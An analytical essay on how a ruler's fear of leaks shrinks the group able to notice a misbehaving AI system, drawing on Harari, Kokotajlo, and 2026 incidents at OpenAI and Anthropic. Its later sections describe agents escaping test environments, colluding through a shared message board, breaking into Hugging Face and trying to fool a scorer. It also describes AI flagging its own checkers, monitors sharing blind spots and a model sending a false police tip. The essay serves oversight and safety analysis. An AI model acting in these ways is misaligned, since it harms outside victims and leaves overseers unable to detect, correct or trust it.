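# How fear of leaks reduces the number of people who understand a ruler's AI systems

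## What it takes for people to notice and report a misbehaving AI

Rulers who own a secret weapon or source of intelligence usually let few people know how it works, since anyone who knows could sell the secret, publish it or use it against them. When the secret is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, this also reduces the number of people who could tell that it had begun to do something its owner did not want, because they are largely the same people who know enough to leak how it works.

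Suppose a head of state uses an AI system to advise him on security. The system reads intercepted messages, police reports and army personnel files, and each morning it gives him a list of officers who may be plotting. He has no way to check the list himself, but nine people do, a few engineers who maintain the system and a few analysts who see the reports it works from. Then a foreign newspaper describes the system in some detail. The head of state suspects the nine, dismisses four of them and forbids the other five to discuss the system with each other. The newspaper prints nothing further, so to him these measures appear to have worked. But if the system starts to ignore certain reports, only five people remain who could notice, and they are not allowed to tell each other what they have seen.

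No ruler is known to have lost control of an AI system in this way, so the evidence is mostly analogy. Some comes from AI companies, where staff have caught some cases of misbehaving systems and missed others. The rest comes from how autocrats, intelligence agencies and nuclear programmes have treated people who knew their secrets.

### Misalignment, misbehaviour and the informed circle

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or follows rules, other than those its developers or owner intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which can also count the intentions of users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower definition fits better here because the control at risk is the ruler's own. Under it, a system that faithfully helps a tyrant find his enemies is aligned with its owner, however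 bad that is for everyone else.

People can observe an AI system's misbehaviour, meaning an act that its owner did not want and would stop if he knew of it, but they cannot observe misalignment directly. Misbehaviour can occur without misalignment, as when a faulty connection causes a well-aligned system to do something its owner would hate. A misaligned system may also behave perfectly for months.

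Need-to-know is the rule that a person learns only what his own task requires. Compartmentation applies that rule to a whole project, dividing it so that each group knows only its own part. Both are ordinary tools of secrecy, and democracies use them too. But they can make a misbehaving AI harder to catch by shrinking the informed circle, meaning the people who know enough about the system, and see enough of what it does, to recognise misbehaviour. Nine people could know about the system and the informed circle might still be empty if the engineers saw only its records and the analysts saw only the original police reports. Noticing that the system had ignored a report would require comparing the reports with the records.

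### Four steps, and how each one fails

To catch an AI misbehaving, someone has to see the evidence, understand what it means, report it, and reach a person who will act on it. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other three work. Suppose a head of state's AI system starts to ignore every report that contradicts its earlier warnings. When the police clear a colonel it had named as a plotter, he stays on its list of suspects.

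The omission may go unseen because nobody opens the server records that show it, even though the analysts would have understood them at once and spoken up. An analyst who does look may notice that the police report had no effect but blame a clerk's delay. If she reads the evidence correctly, she may still keep quiet because she remembers what happened to her four colleagues. If she speaks, her warning may go to the official who bought the system and would look foolish if the system were wrong. Even if the warning reaches the head of state, the response may be to wonder why she is so keen to clear the colonel. A suspicious ruler is especially likely to distrust a warning that the system is wrong about a traitor, because a traitor's friend would send the same warning.

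The early steps have already gone wrong at AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during hacking exercises that should have had no connection to the internet. The earliest dated from April. In one, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 machines. Anthropic already had the records, and once staff searched them, they identified all three incidents by the following day. The two victims that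 Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Staff in a secret state programme might also read a rival's disclosure, but at least one of them would need access to the programme's records and permission to search them.

In another, smaller case, on July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

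People can see an AI misbehave before they understand why it did. In July Anthropic judged the hacking incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the tests. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, while the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. By September Anthropic was calling the models' actions misaligned. Its researchers had edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the targets were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The July judgment was hedged and not foolish, but it is easy to stop investigating once the equipment seems to be at fault. Anthropic seems to have changed its view because people who had the records kept testing the first explanation.

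The whole process, from detecting misbehaviour to stopping it, can work quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI developers delegate their own research to AI, describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes after that, and the run ended two and a half hours later. Even with automated detection, somebody still had to know what the alert meant and be able to get the run stopped.

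### How fear of leaks weakens the chain

Much of the damage probably happens before a ruler dismisses anybody, because he never tells most of the people who could have helped. A statistician at the national university might have spotted the pattern in the colonel's case within an hour, but she doesn't know the list exists. The same goes for an outside evaluator, a person or body that is given access to examine an AI system but isn't employed by its developer. Nobody counts how many people are left out this way.

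Removal (the dismissal, arrest or exclusion of staff whom the ruler suspects of leaking or disloyalty) takes away people who already know the system. A replacement may need a year to learn what its output normally looks like. Suspicion is also more likely to fall on employees who are about to find a fault, because asking awkward questions, copying records to check them and talking to colleagues in other sections can all look like leaking.

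Some of those who remain stop speaking up. The ruler only wanted them to stop talking to outsiders, but it is hard to punish people for talking without making them wary of talking to anyone, including him. The circle then loses independent judgment, which is an assessment by someone who can see the evidence, does not rely on another person's conclusion and can disagree without being punished. This can happen even if the number of people in the circle stays the same.

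A ruler can instead have software monitor the AI systems. This appeals to a ruler who fears leaks, because it leaves fewer people who could talk to a newspaper, and software is often better than people at noticing possible misbehavior. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The weekly total is perhaps 50 to 100 million transcripts, more than any staff could read. AI companies adopted these monitors to cope with volume and speed, so their experience is evidence of what happens to human review when software replaces it, but little evidence of a ruler's motives.

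An AI monitor may have the same weaknesses as the system it monitors. A group has a common blind spot when none of its members can detect a fault because they all share the same information, training or tools. If the head of state's system and its monitor derive from the same underlying model, both may treat the missing police report as sensible filtering. Pistillo and colleagues identify this risk and add that nobody has published a test of how well the final human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. They also cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A ruler who reads only the daily summary is in much the same position as those participants.

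An automated monitoring system can still report to a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built after the hacking incidents, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect. When a model tries to escape a test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, but a ruler could install the same program without the alert.

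### Why a ruler may accept the loss

A ruler has good reason to fear his own people. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) cites a count in which coups by one elite group against another accounted for 35% of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, while regime change imposed from abroad accounted for fewer than one in twenty. No misbehaving AI has ever toppled a ruler. A ruler also finds out about a leak when he reads it in the newspaper, but nothing shows him when someone has failed to give a warning.

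The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin formalized this reasoning in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). They studied the loyalty–competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able subordinates, who are more dangerous to him, and loyal ones, who are less able. In their model, a ruler needs a close deputy, the vizier, and a plotter may try to buy the vizier's help. The vizier gains from betraying the ruler if the plot succeeds but suffers badly if it fails. Only an able vizier can tell a strong plotter from a weak one, so he stays loyal while the ruler is safe and changes sides when the ruler is in real danger.

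In a hypothetical example, strong plotters succeed 80% of the time, weak ones succeed 20% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Betrayal is worth the risk only if the chance of success is above 60%. A vizier who can tell the two kinds apart joins every strong plotter who asks, but one who can't stays loyal, because a plotter of unknown strength has only a 50% chance of success.

A secure ruler can therefore risk appointing able people, because they will seldom meet a plot worth joining. The weaker a ruler's hold on power, the more he gains by choosing mediocre people instead. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a summary for The Moscow Times, Sonin described the work as a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

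The knowledge that lets technical staff recognise misbehaviour also lets them tamper with the system or tell an enemy where it fails. For most of them, this is only a cruder version of the trade-off a ruler faces with viziers, because an engineer probably has no special insight into whether a coup would succeed. The parallel is closer in the head of state's case, where anyone who can check the daily list of plotters also learns how much danger the ruler is in. That is the same knowledge that distinguishes an able vizier from a dull one.

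The trade-off can also worsen over time. In Egorov and Sonin's later model, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), a ruler who represses his rivals faces fewer threats but has more to lose, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, explains that a ruler who has crushed others can expect the same treatment if he falls, so he represses further. In the end state, better-informed subordinates have no chance of stopping a disastrous decision.

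These are models, and there is less evidence for them. Mattingly tested a related idea on more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army. Since nobody can observe loyalty or ability directly, he measured loyalty by past career ties to a top party leader, and professional skill by education, training and combat experience. Around the leadership splits and protests of 1987 and 1989 and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, the share of generals on the party's Central Committee with such ties rose from 21% to 39%. When tension with the United States over Taiwan grew from the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23%.

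The finding about foreign threats counts against the argument, or at least limits it, because a ruler who needs his AI against a capable foreign rival has a reason to keep people who understand it. The finding about domestic threats supports the argument but is less robust. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results with Mattingly's data, but found that they changed substantially in sign and size under other definitions of a period of domestic threat. The results for foreign threats kept their sign more reliably.

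Francois, Rainer and Trebbi provide some support for this in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*. They studied cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa after independence and found that a minister's risk of losing office rises at first, then drops once he is entrenched. They attribute much of the lack of competence in these governments to leaders' concern for their own survival.

### The argument in numbered premises

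1. An AI system on which a ruler relies may misbehave in ways that he cannot see for himself.
2. People catch the misbehaviour only if somebody sees it, understands it, reports it and reaches a person who acts.
3. A ruler who fears leaks and betrayal tells fewer people, removes those he suspects, frightens the rest into silence or gives their work to software.
4. Some of the people he loses in this way would have caught misbehaviour that the remaining ones miss.
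5. Software monitors, outside evaluators and other substitutes do not make up the difference.
6. The ruler does not correct the loss, either because he never learns of it or because he fears betrayal more.

Conclusion: the more a ruler fears leaks, the likelier it is that misbehaviour by his AI system continues unchecked.

Premise 4 is open to question. A small circle is worse placed to see and understand misbehaviour, but it may be better placed to reach somebody who acts. Five people who see the ruler every day may get a warning to him within the hour, whereas a warning from fifty people in a ministry would pass through several offices, where officials have their own reasons to soften it. Each additional person with access could also tamper with the system, and tampering can make it misbehave.

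## The argument as Yuval Noah Harari and Daniel Kokotajlo make it

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, explains why dictators who distrust their subordinates might come to depend on an AI system instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, writes about an American company that builds a very powerful system in secret and tells the president about it. He explains why so few people would be in a position to warn a ruler about such a system.

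### Why one ruler is easier to win over than a democracy

In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators are probably the weakest point in humanity's defences against AI. His argument starts from how autocrats usually lose power. He told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An AI that reads everything and briefs the ruler is another subordinate, possibly more capable than any general, and the ruler may have no idea how to control it.

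Harari says in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that even if an AI gathering power in a democracy such as the United States learned to manipulate the president, it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a highly centralised state, it would have to manipulate only one paranoid person. Harari expects this to be very easy, since concubines, eunuchs and counsellors have done it for centuries.

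That seems too strong. A paranoid ruler needs much less evidence to believe that a general is plotting than to believe that the general is loyal. Unfortunately, this still favours a misbehaving AI, because its misbehaviour is less likely to be discovered when the ruler trusts fewer people.

Harari argues that power lies where "the information channels merge", and his main historical example is the emperor Tiberius. In AD 26 Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri and left much of the government to Sejanus, the commander of the imperial bodyguard. Sejanus controlled both the guards and the emperor's communications. If Tiberius had moved against him openly, Sejanus could have kept him on Capri and told the Senate and the army that he was too ill to travel. According to Harari, Tiberius escaped because Sejanus was so absorbed in running the empire that he lost track of the details of security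 in Rome. Tiberius secretly won the support of Macro, who commanded the city's fire brigade and night watch, and Macro overthrew Sejanus. Tiberius rewarded Macro with command of the guard, and a few years later Macro had Tiberius killed, though ancient writers disagree about this and some thought the death was natural.

Tiberius survived Sejanus because he could still reach someone Sejanus did not control. The ancient historian Josephus adds that the emperor learned of the plot from his sister-in-law Antonia, who sent a letter to Capri with a trusted slave. A ruler who has removed everyone he suspects may have nobody like Macro or Antonia left. A surveillance system also would not be too busy to keep track of the night watch.

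The comparison is weaker on motive, because Sejanus was ambitious and a faulty AI may have no ambitions. A reviewer for Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* makes this objection to Harari's whole book, arguing that he credits AI with agency and intent it lacks, since it depends on goals that people set.

But an AI can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Harari's example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company's algorithms were designed to keep people on the site longer, and through trial and error they came to promote hatred and outrage, which did this well. Facebook's internal research estimated that the algorithm had automatically played 53% of the videos people watched in Myanmar. Nobody had to program it to harm the Rohingya, the minority that much of this material targeted. A security system designed to find traitors could do similar harm by flagging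 loyal people. So the reviewer's objection weakens the idea of an AI that schemes for power much more than the idea of a ruler whose AI is wrong and who has nobody to tell him.

### The AI that accuses a minister

Harari also imagines a dictator whose security algorithm wakes him with a warning that his defence minister is about to stage a coup. According to the summary in *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, the dictator may die if he ignores the warning, but if he acts on it, he has let the algorithm decide who lives and who dies. He still holds office, but real power has started to pass to the system he relies on for information.

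Some invented numbers show why the choice is difficult. Suppose that ten of a regime's 1,000 senior officials are plotting. The system flags nine of them, along with 5% of the 990 loyal officials, or about 50 people. Only nine of the roughly 59 people flagged are plotters, so each accusation has about a 15% chance of being true. A dictator who knew this might still arrest the minister, since a 15% chance of being killed by morning is very high. But he probably doesn't know the error rate, because working it out would take people who could investigate the accusations independently.

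Arresting the minister also gets rid of the evidence that would show whether he was plotting a coup, because the arrest prevents any coup he had planned. Whether the minister was guilty or innocent, the dictator is alive the next day and likely to trust the system a little more.

Harari argues that a human institution with the skill and authority to check the AI would also be strong enough to limit the dictator, which he calls the dictator's dilemma. The institution would have to be able to tell the dictator that the minister was innocent and protect its staff from being imprisoned for saying so, and few dictators tolerate that kind of independence. Harari adds that authoritarian regimes are used to treating a party or a leader as infallible, and may easily come to treat a machine the same way.

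### How an AI can change who watches it

When the ruler uses an AI to find disloyal staff, the staff it reports on may include the people who check the AI. Kokotajlo predicts that security teams at AI companies will also want to use advanced systems to work out which employees might be leaking.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 officials know enough to check the system. Because checking can look like leaking, the system flags 30% of them each year instead of the usual 5%. If the ruler removes everyone it flags and trains no replacements, about seven of the 20 are left after three years, compared with about 17 at the usual rate.

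All of this could happen if the system simply misclassified checking as betrayal, as human security officers sometimes do, even if it wasn't trying to protect itself. A system that was trying to avoid correction could be more selective, and might accuse only the people who had asked for its records. The two cases would look much the same to the ruler.

An AI that makes appointments can have the same effect more slowly. In a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, which Barmé published in *Viral Alarm* (2020), Harari suggested a science fiction story in which the Chinese Communist Party lets an algorithm choose its lower-ranking officials. The algorithm follows the party's 80 million members and learns from experience. Soon nobody understands why it promotes one person over another, but the leaders trust it. If the Politburo, the party's top leadership, later decides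 that this has gone too far, the algorithm will already have picked everyone below it. No evidence suggests that the party has done this, and leaders who care about their own patronage would have strong reasons not to.

Tang suggested that people should have several assistants and compare their advice, so that the others could warn them if one consistently acted against their interests. A ruler could do the same with AI systems. This would probably catch some faults unique to one system, but it would do little about a blind spot they all shared, such as a tendency to treat the copying of records as suspicious.

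The ruler could also order the system not to report on the people who check it. But they understand his most sensitive secret, so he would be exempting the people he fears most from his surveillance. He could have a second security service watch them, but its officers would have to learn enough about the system to tell checking from leaking, so even more people would know the secret.

### Kokotajlo's secret project

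Kokotajlo published his version in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance somebody will build it before 2030.

Kokotajlo predicts that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and enemies who might get the project shut down. When he wrote, he guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected leaders to try to keep AGI secret for longer, and to find this easier because AI systems could do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

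Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would then know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would judge whether those systems were aligned. They would report to a similarly small group of company leaders and a few officials from the executive branch, who would decide which worries to take seriously.

Some of these decisions would be very hard, such as whether the AI should obey its official instructions even if the people who issue them have become corrupt, or whose side it should take in a conflict between the company and the government. Kokotajlo also imagines engineers proposing a redesign that would let people monitor the system's thinking. The redesign would take time and money and make the system somewhat less capable, and it might not work. Since the present system seems to behave well, a small group in a hurry could easily reject the redesign.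 Outside experts might argue for it, but any of them could leak information, so he expects the White House to consult few.

Kokotajlo also explains why a company would tell the president about its AI project. If the company keeps him in the dark and an employee then goes to him with a warning, he may be alarmed enough to stop the project. So the company tells him early and asks him to help protect a dangerous technology from China. If an employee later comes forward, the president already shares the secret, and his first thought is that the employee is a traitor. He lacks the technical knowledge to judge the warning.

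The employee in this story has seen the evidence, understood it and reached the most powerful person in the country, but this does no good. That outcome is a guess about how a president would behave. A president who feared becoming the company's puppet might welcome a second opinion, and a new president might not feel bound by the old one's promises. But the guess is plausible for any ruler who learned about a system from the people who built it and first heard of it as a security problem.

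Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. This depends on secrecy and also on his assumption that rushed development will create at least a few faults that the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing. A few dozen able people may be enough to catch such faults if they are rare, while even ten thousand may not be enough if AI systems can hide them almost perfectly. The number of people matters most between these extremes, when evidence exists but takes many different attempts to find.

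His rough probabilities don't match his list. The list has five types of misalignment followed by a fully aligned system, but he gives percentages for seven types, numbered 0 to 6, and they add up to 95. Misalignment gets 80% if the fully aligned system is "Type 6" (15%), and 60% if it is "Type 0" (35%). Both readings fit his statement that misalignment is the most likely outcome, and he says it is very difficult to put numbers on these things.

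His idea of misalignment is also broader than the one used here. It includes a system that does exactly what its creators wanted but reflects their vanity or recklessness, which a ruler would not call a fault. It also includes a system that has the intended goals but produces disastrous effects nobody foresaw, much as a contract can have a loophole its drafters missed. A larger group would probably help most with this last type, since different readers tend to find different loopholes.

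Kokotajlo and several co-authors dramatised the argument in *AI 2027* (2025), a work of fiction written as a forecast. At one point in the story, only an "elite silo" knows the full abilities of a leading company's newest AI. This group consists of the team that works on the system, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen government officials and many Chinese spies. It excludes the public and most of Congress. The story illustrates Kokotajlo's argument, but it is not evidence that events would go that way.

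A leader may also have other reasons to keep the group small. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that leaders could cite security to claim exclusive access to powerful AI systems, then use those systems to seize power. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a sincere claim from a pretext, because the people who could judge whether the threat was real would often be the ones who had just lost access.

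Kokotajlo's scenario also weakens Harari's contrast between dictatorships and democracies. Congress, the courts and the press can resist an AI's influence over a president only if they know the AI exists and roughly what it does. If a democracy keeps its most important AI project inside the executive branch, that project has something close to the single point of failure Harari sees in a dictatorship. But the democracy still has elections and a press that publishes leaks, so its secrets probably wouldn't last as long as a dictatorship's.

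### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for keeping at least part of an AI system secret. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. A foreign government might bribe or blackmail any engineer who can copy them. Kokotajlo agrees that terrorists should not have the weights, but he wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study those systems and criticise the company's evidence that they are safe. None of this requires handing over the weights, because researchers can send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers.

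Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would set off a race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, so news of a rival's progress would add little to it. He expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI progress even if it is kept secret, as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He also takes the concentration of power more seriously than he did, and thinks that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse that power.

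The claim about China has some second-hand support. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it wanted. If they are right, secrecy keeps out domestic critics who might notice a fault, but not the foreign spies it is meant to stop. Secrecy may still be useful, because a spy who knows that a system exists may not have its weights, and stronger security might keep them out of reach.

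American competitors are a harder problem for Kokotajlo. In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader doubts that US companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Publishing internal results could show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money. Rivals might also train their own models on the leading model's answers. Another reader replies that people in the industry and their investors already more or less know what is going on. The public lacks a credible source, so it can dismiss the rumours as hype.

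That reply seems partly right, but it is more convincing about the existence of a capability than about how a company achieved it. The first reader also worries that transparency could harm the more careful companies, if those that take security seriously also spend the most on safety. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle this.

A larger group would also give a misaligned AI more people to manipulate. One commenter makes nearly the opposite point, that such an AI would want few people to know what it could do and would try to persuade those few to keep it secret, even if they had promised to be open. Both can be true, since a large group is more dangerous if one deceived engineer can do serious harm, for instance by giving the AI access to another network, but safer if one undeceived engineer is enough to raise the alarm. A careful ruler would therefore want many people who could inspect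 the system and very few who could change it, though he may be much more willing to limit who can change it than to let many people inspect it.

Rulers also have their own reasons to be wary of AI. Harari told Gardels that he would advise autocrats not to rush to embrace it, since it could become a subordinate far more powerful than they are. In *Nexus*, he notes that a regime cannot frighten a chatbot as it can a journalist. Authoritarian governments rely on people to know which official statements to take literally. Russia's constitution promises free speech, for example, but Russians understand that it is unwise to rely on that promise. An AI that learned from official texts might take it literally.

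A ruler who worries about this will be slower to hand power to an AI, and he may keep people to watch it, but he may well have them watch for the wrong thing. Censors who check whether a system criticises the war will not notice that it has stopped reading police reports. And an official who finds that the system contradicts the government has to repeat the forbidden statement to report it.

### Kokotajlo's remedies and the law

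Kokotajlo wants the heads of AI companies to say publicly that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He then proposes commitments or regulations that would make secrecy hard to keep up:

- Once its systems pass certain scores, a company would publish the best results of its internal models on all the capabilities that matter.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, to attack it and to study its alignment.
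- The company would publish a safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that its systems do not endanger the public, and keep it up to date. Its own employees could criticise this case in public without asking permission.

He estimates that this would put between ten and a thousand times more brainpower into analysing the safety cases and looking for misalignment. The estimate is loose, and even ten thousand researchers would add little if they all ran the same test. He admits the same small group would still make the decisions, but he expects a more representative range of people to contribute to the debate. Most outsiders would also not depend on the company for their jobs, so they should find it easier to judge independently. The measures could produce many more warnings, but they would not oblige anyone to act on them. He says he is less sure of these particular policies than of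 the problem.

The remedies work better for a general-purpose AI than for the system that gives a head of state his daily list of plotters. Outside researchers can test a chatbot without learning state secrets, but to test the list properly they would have to see the intercepted messages and the names. A ruler could let them test the underlying model on invented cases. That might reveal a general tendency to ignore contradictory reports, but they would not find out how the system had handled a particular colonel's case.

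Some American states now require part of what Kokotajlo asked for. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

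These laws make it harder for a company to keep a known incident secret, but the company still decides how many of its staff know enough to recognise one. California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, and a company could reduce their number by employing fewer people to do that work. The protected channels include reports to federal authorities, which would not help much in Kokotajlo's scenario, where the president has already taken the company's side. The reporting deadlines also don't help if nobody at the company has noticed the incident.

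Independent inspection would go further. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of these measures provides for access on the scale of Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers.

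The draft bill's evaluators would be independent of the company, which would be a real improvement on Kokotajlo's few dozen insiders. But the president would still have power over them, because the bill would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head he appoints. If he had already decided that the company's critics were traitors, he could replace the officials the evaluators report to.

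All of these measures apply to companies, and none binds a head of state who runs his own AI system. An autocrat could copy every one of them for his country's private developers and exempt his security service. He might even be glad to, because he would learn from the incident reports about failures in other AI systems, though not in his own.

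## OpenAI's missed warnings and dismissals in 2026

OpenAI staff saw signs of misbehaviour by the company's AI systems at least three times in the eight weeks before anyone there realised that the systems had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI later dismissed two of the people who had investigated the break-in, along with a colleague, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. This is the closest real case to the argument that fear of leaks reduces the number of people who understand a ruler's AI systems. It matches only partly, because the dismissals came after the missed warnings and nobody has shown that fear of leaks caused OpenAI to miss them.

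### What OpenAI's staff saw between May and July

Almost everything public about who knew what comes from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident. According to the report, during training in May, OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks they couldn't finish because the tasks depended on files they couldn't reach. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser.) On May 12, one agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking whoever found it to upload a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The store gradually became a message board for agents that should have been working separately, and by May 26 some of them had used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

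Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents going online without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or whom the team told. This was probably the easiest warning to act on, because the research model that later carried out most of the attack trained during the weeks when the message board existed. OpenAI thinks its models learned in training to improvise ways of communicating, and that this made them more likely to do it again later.

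When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that agents had probed the systems around them more and more as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. The models had often described their cheating openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI already had software that read such reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated on agents that wrote code for the company and paid less attention to research runs.

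A second warning came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the staff may have taken the scanning for a normal part of a hacking test.

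The agents kept using the store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator rights over it. Agents had first done so on June 26, the day before the earlier alert. The responders took the store offline, preserved its contents, set up a clean replacement and closed the flaws they knew about. Even then, OpenAI reports, the message board and the importance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But responders had traced an alert to that kind of message board eight days earlier, so somebody in the company knew about it, very probably somebody who worked for those leaders.

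Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had found a different way to leave each other messages. Many of them were again working on tasks they couldn't finish. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Between July 11 and July 13, without anyone at OpenAI noticing, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its live systems and download four private code repositories.

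Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in another run of the hacking test, but at first the staff had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21.

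### Which of the four steps failed

People were fairly good at spotting the evidence until July 8. A team noticed the agents' behaviour in May, and responders noticed it in June and again in early July.

The responders knew a good deal about what the agents had done, but they seem to have treated it as a problem with a test or a piece of software. Closing the flaw solves the problem if the software is at fault, but it only delays a model that keeps looking for ways out and shares them with other agents. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

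Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody kept quiet out of fear. The June warning reached staff who could have recommended stopping the test, but they recommended continuing it. The leaders never learned of the pattern across the three sightings. No single sighting showed that agents had been coordinating for about six weeks and had repeatedly got past the controls on them, but anyone who had known about all three by July 5 would have known this.

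OpenAI's knowledge seems to have become fragmented without anyone planning it. In a state programme that compartmentalises its work, a responder might break the rules by asking other teams whether they had seen anything similar.

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, but giving more people access to it might not have helped much. Most of the clues were in the network and the package store, where other people did find them. The company needed one or two people who could see all the clues at once.

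OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to many more research runs. With hindsight, it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a faster alert would have changed little on June 27, when staff received the alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It plans to specify which teams must take part in the response and who may order a halt.

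### What three outsiders could check in six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site at OpenAI's invitation, two at the end of July and the rest over two visits in August.

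They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Some also persuaded agents with little time left to give up their own tasks for experiments that might help the rest.

Wijk and colleagues' account differs from OpenAI's in at least two places. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more focused on learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

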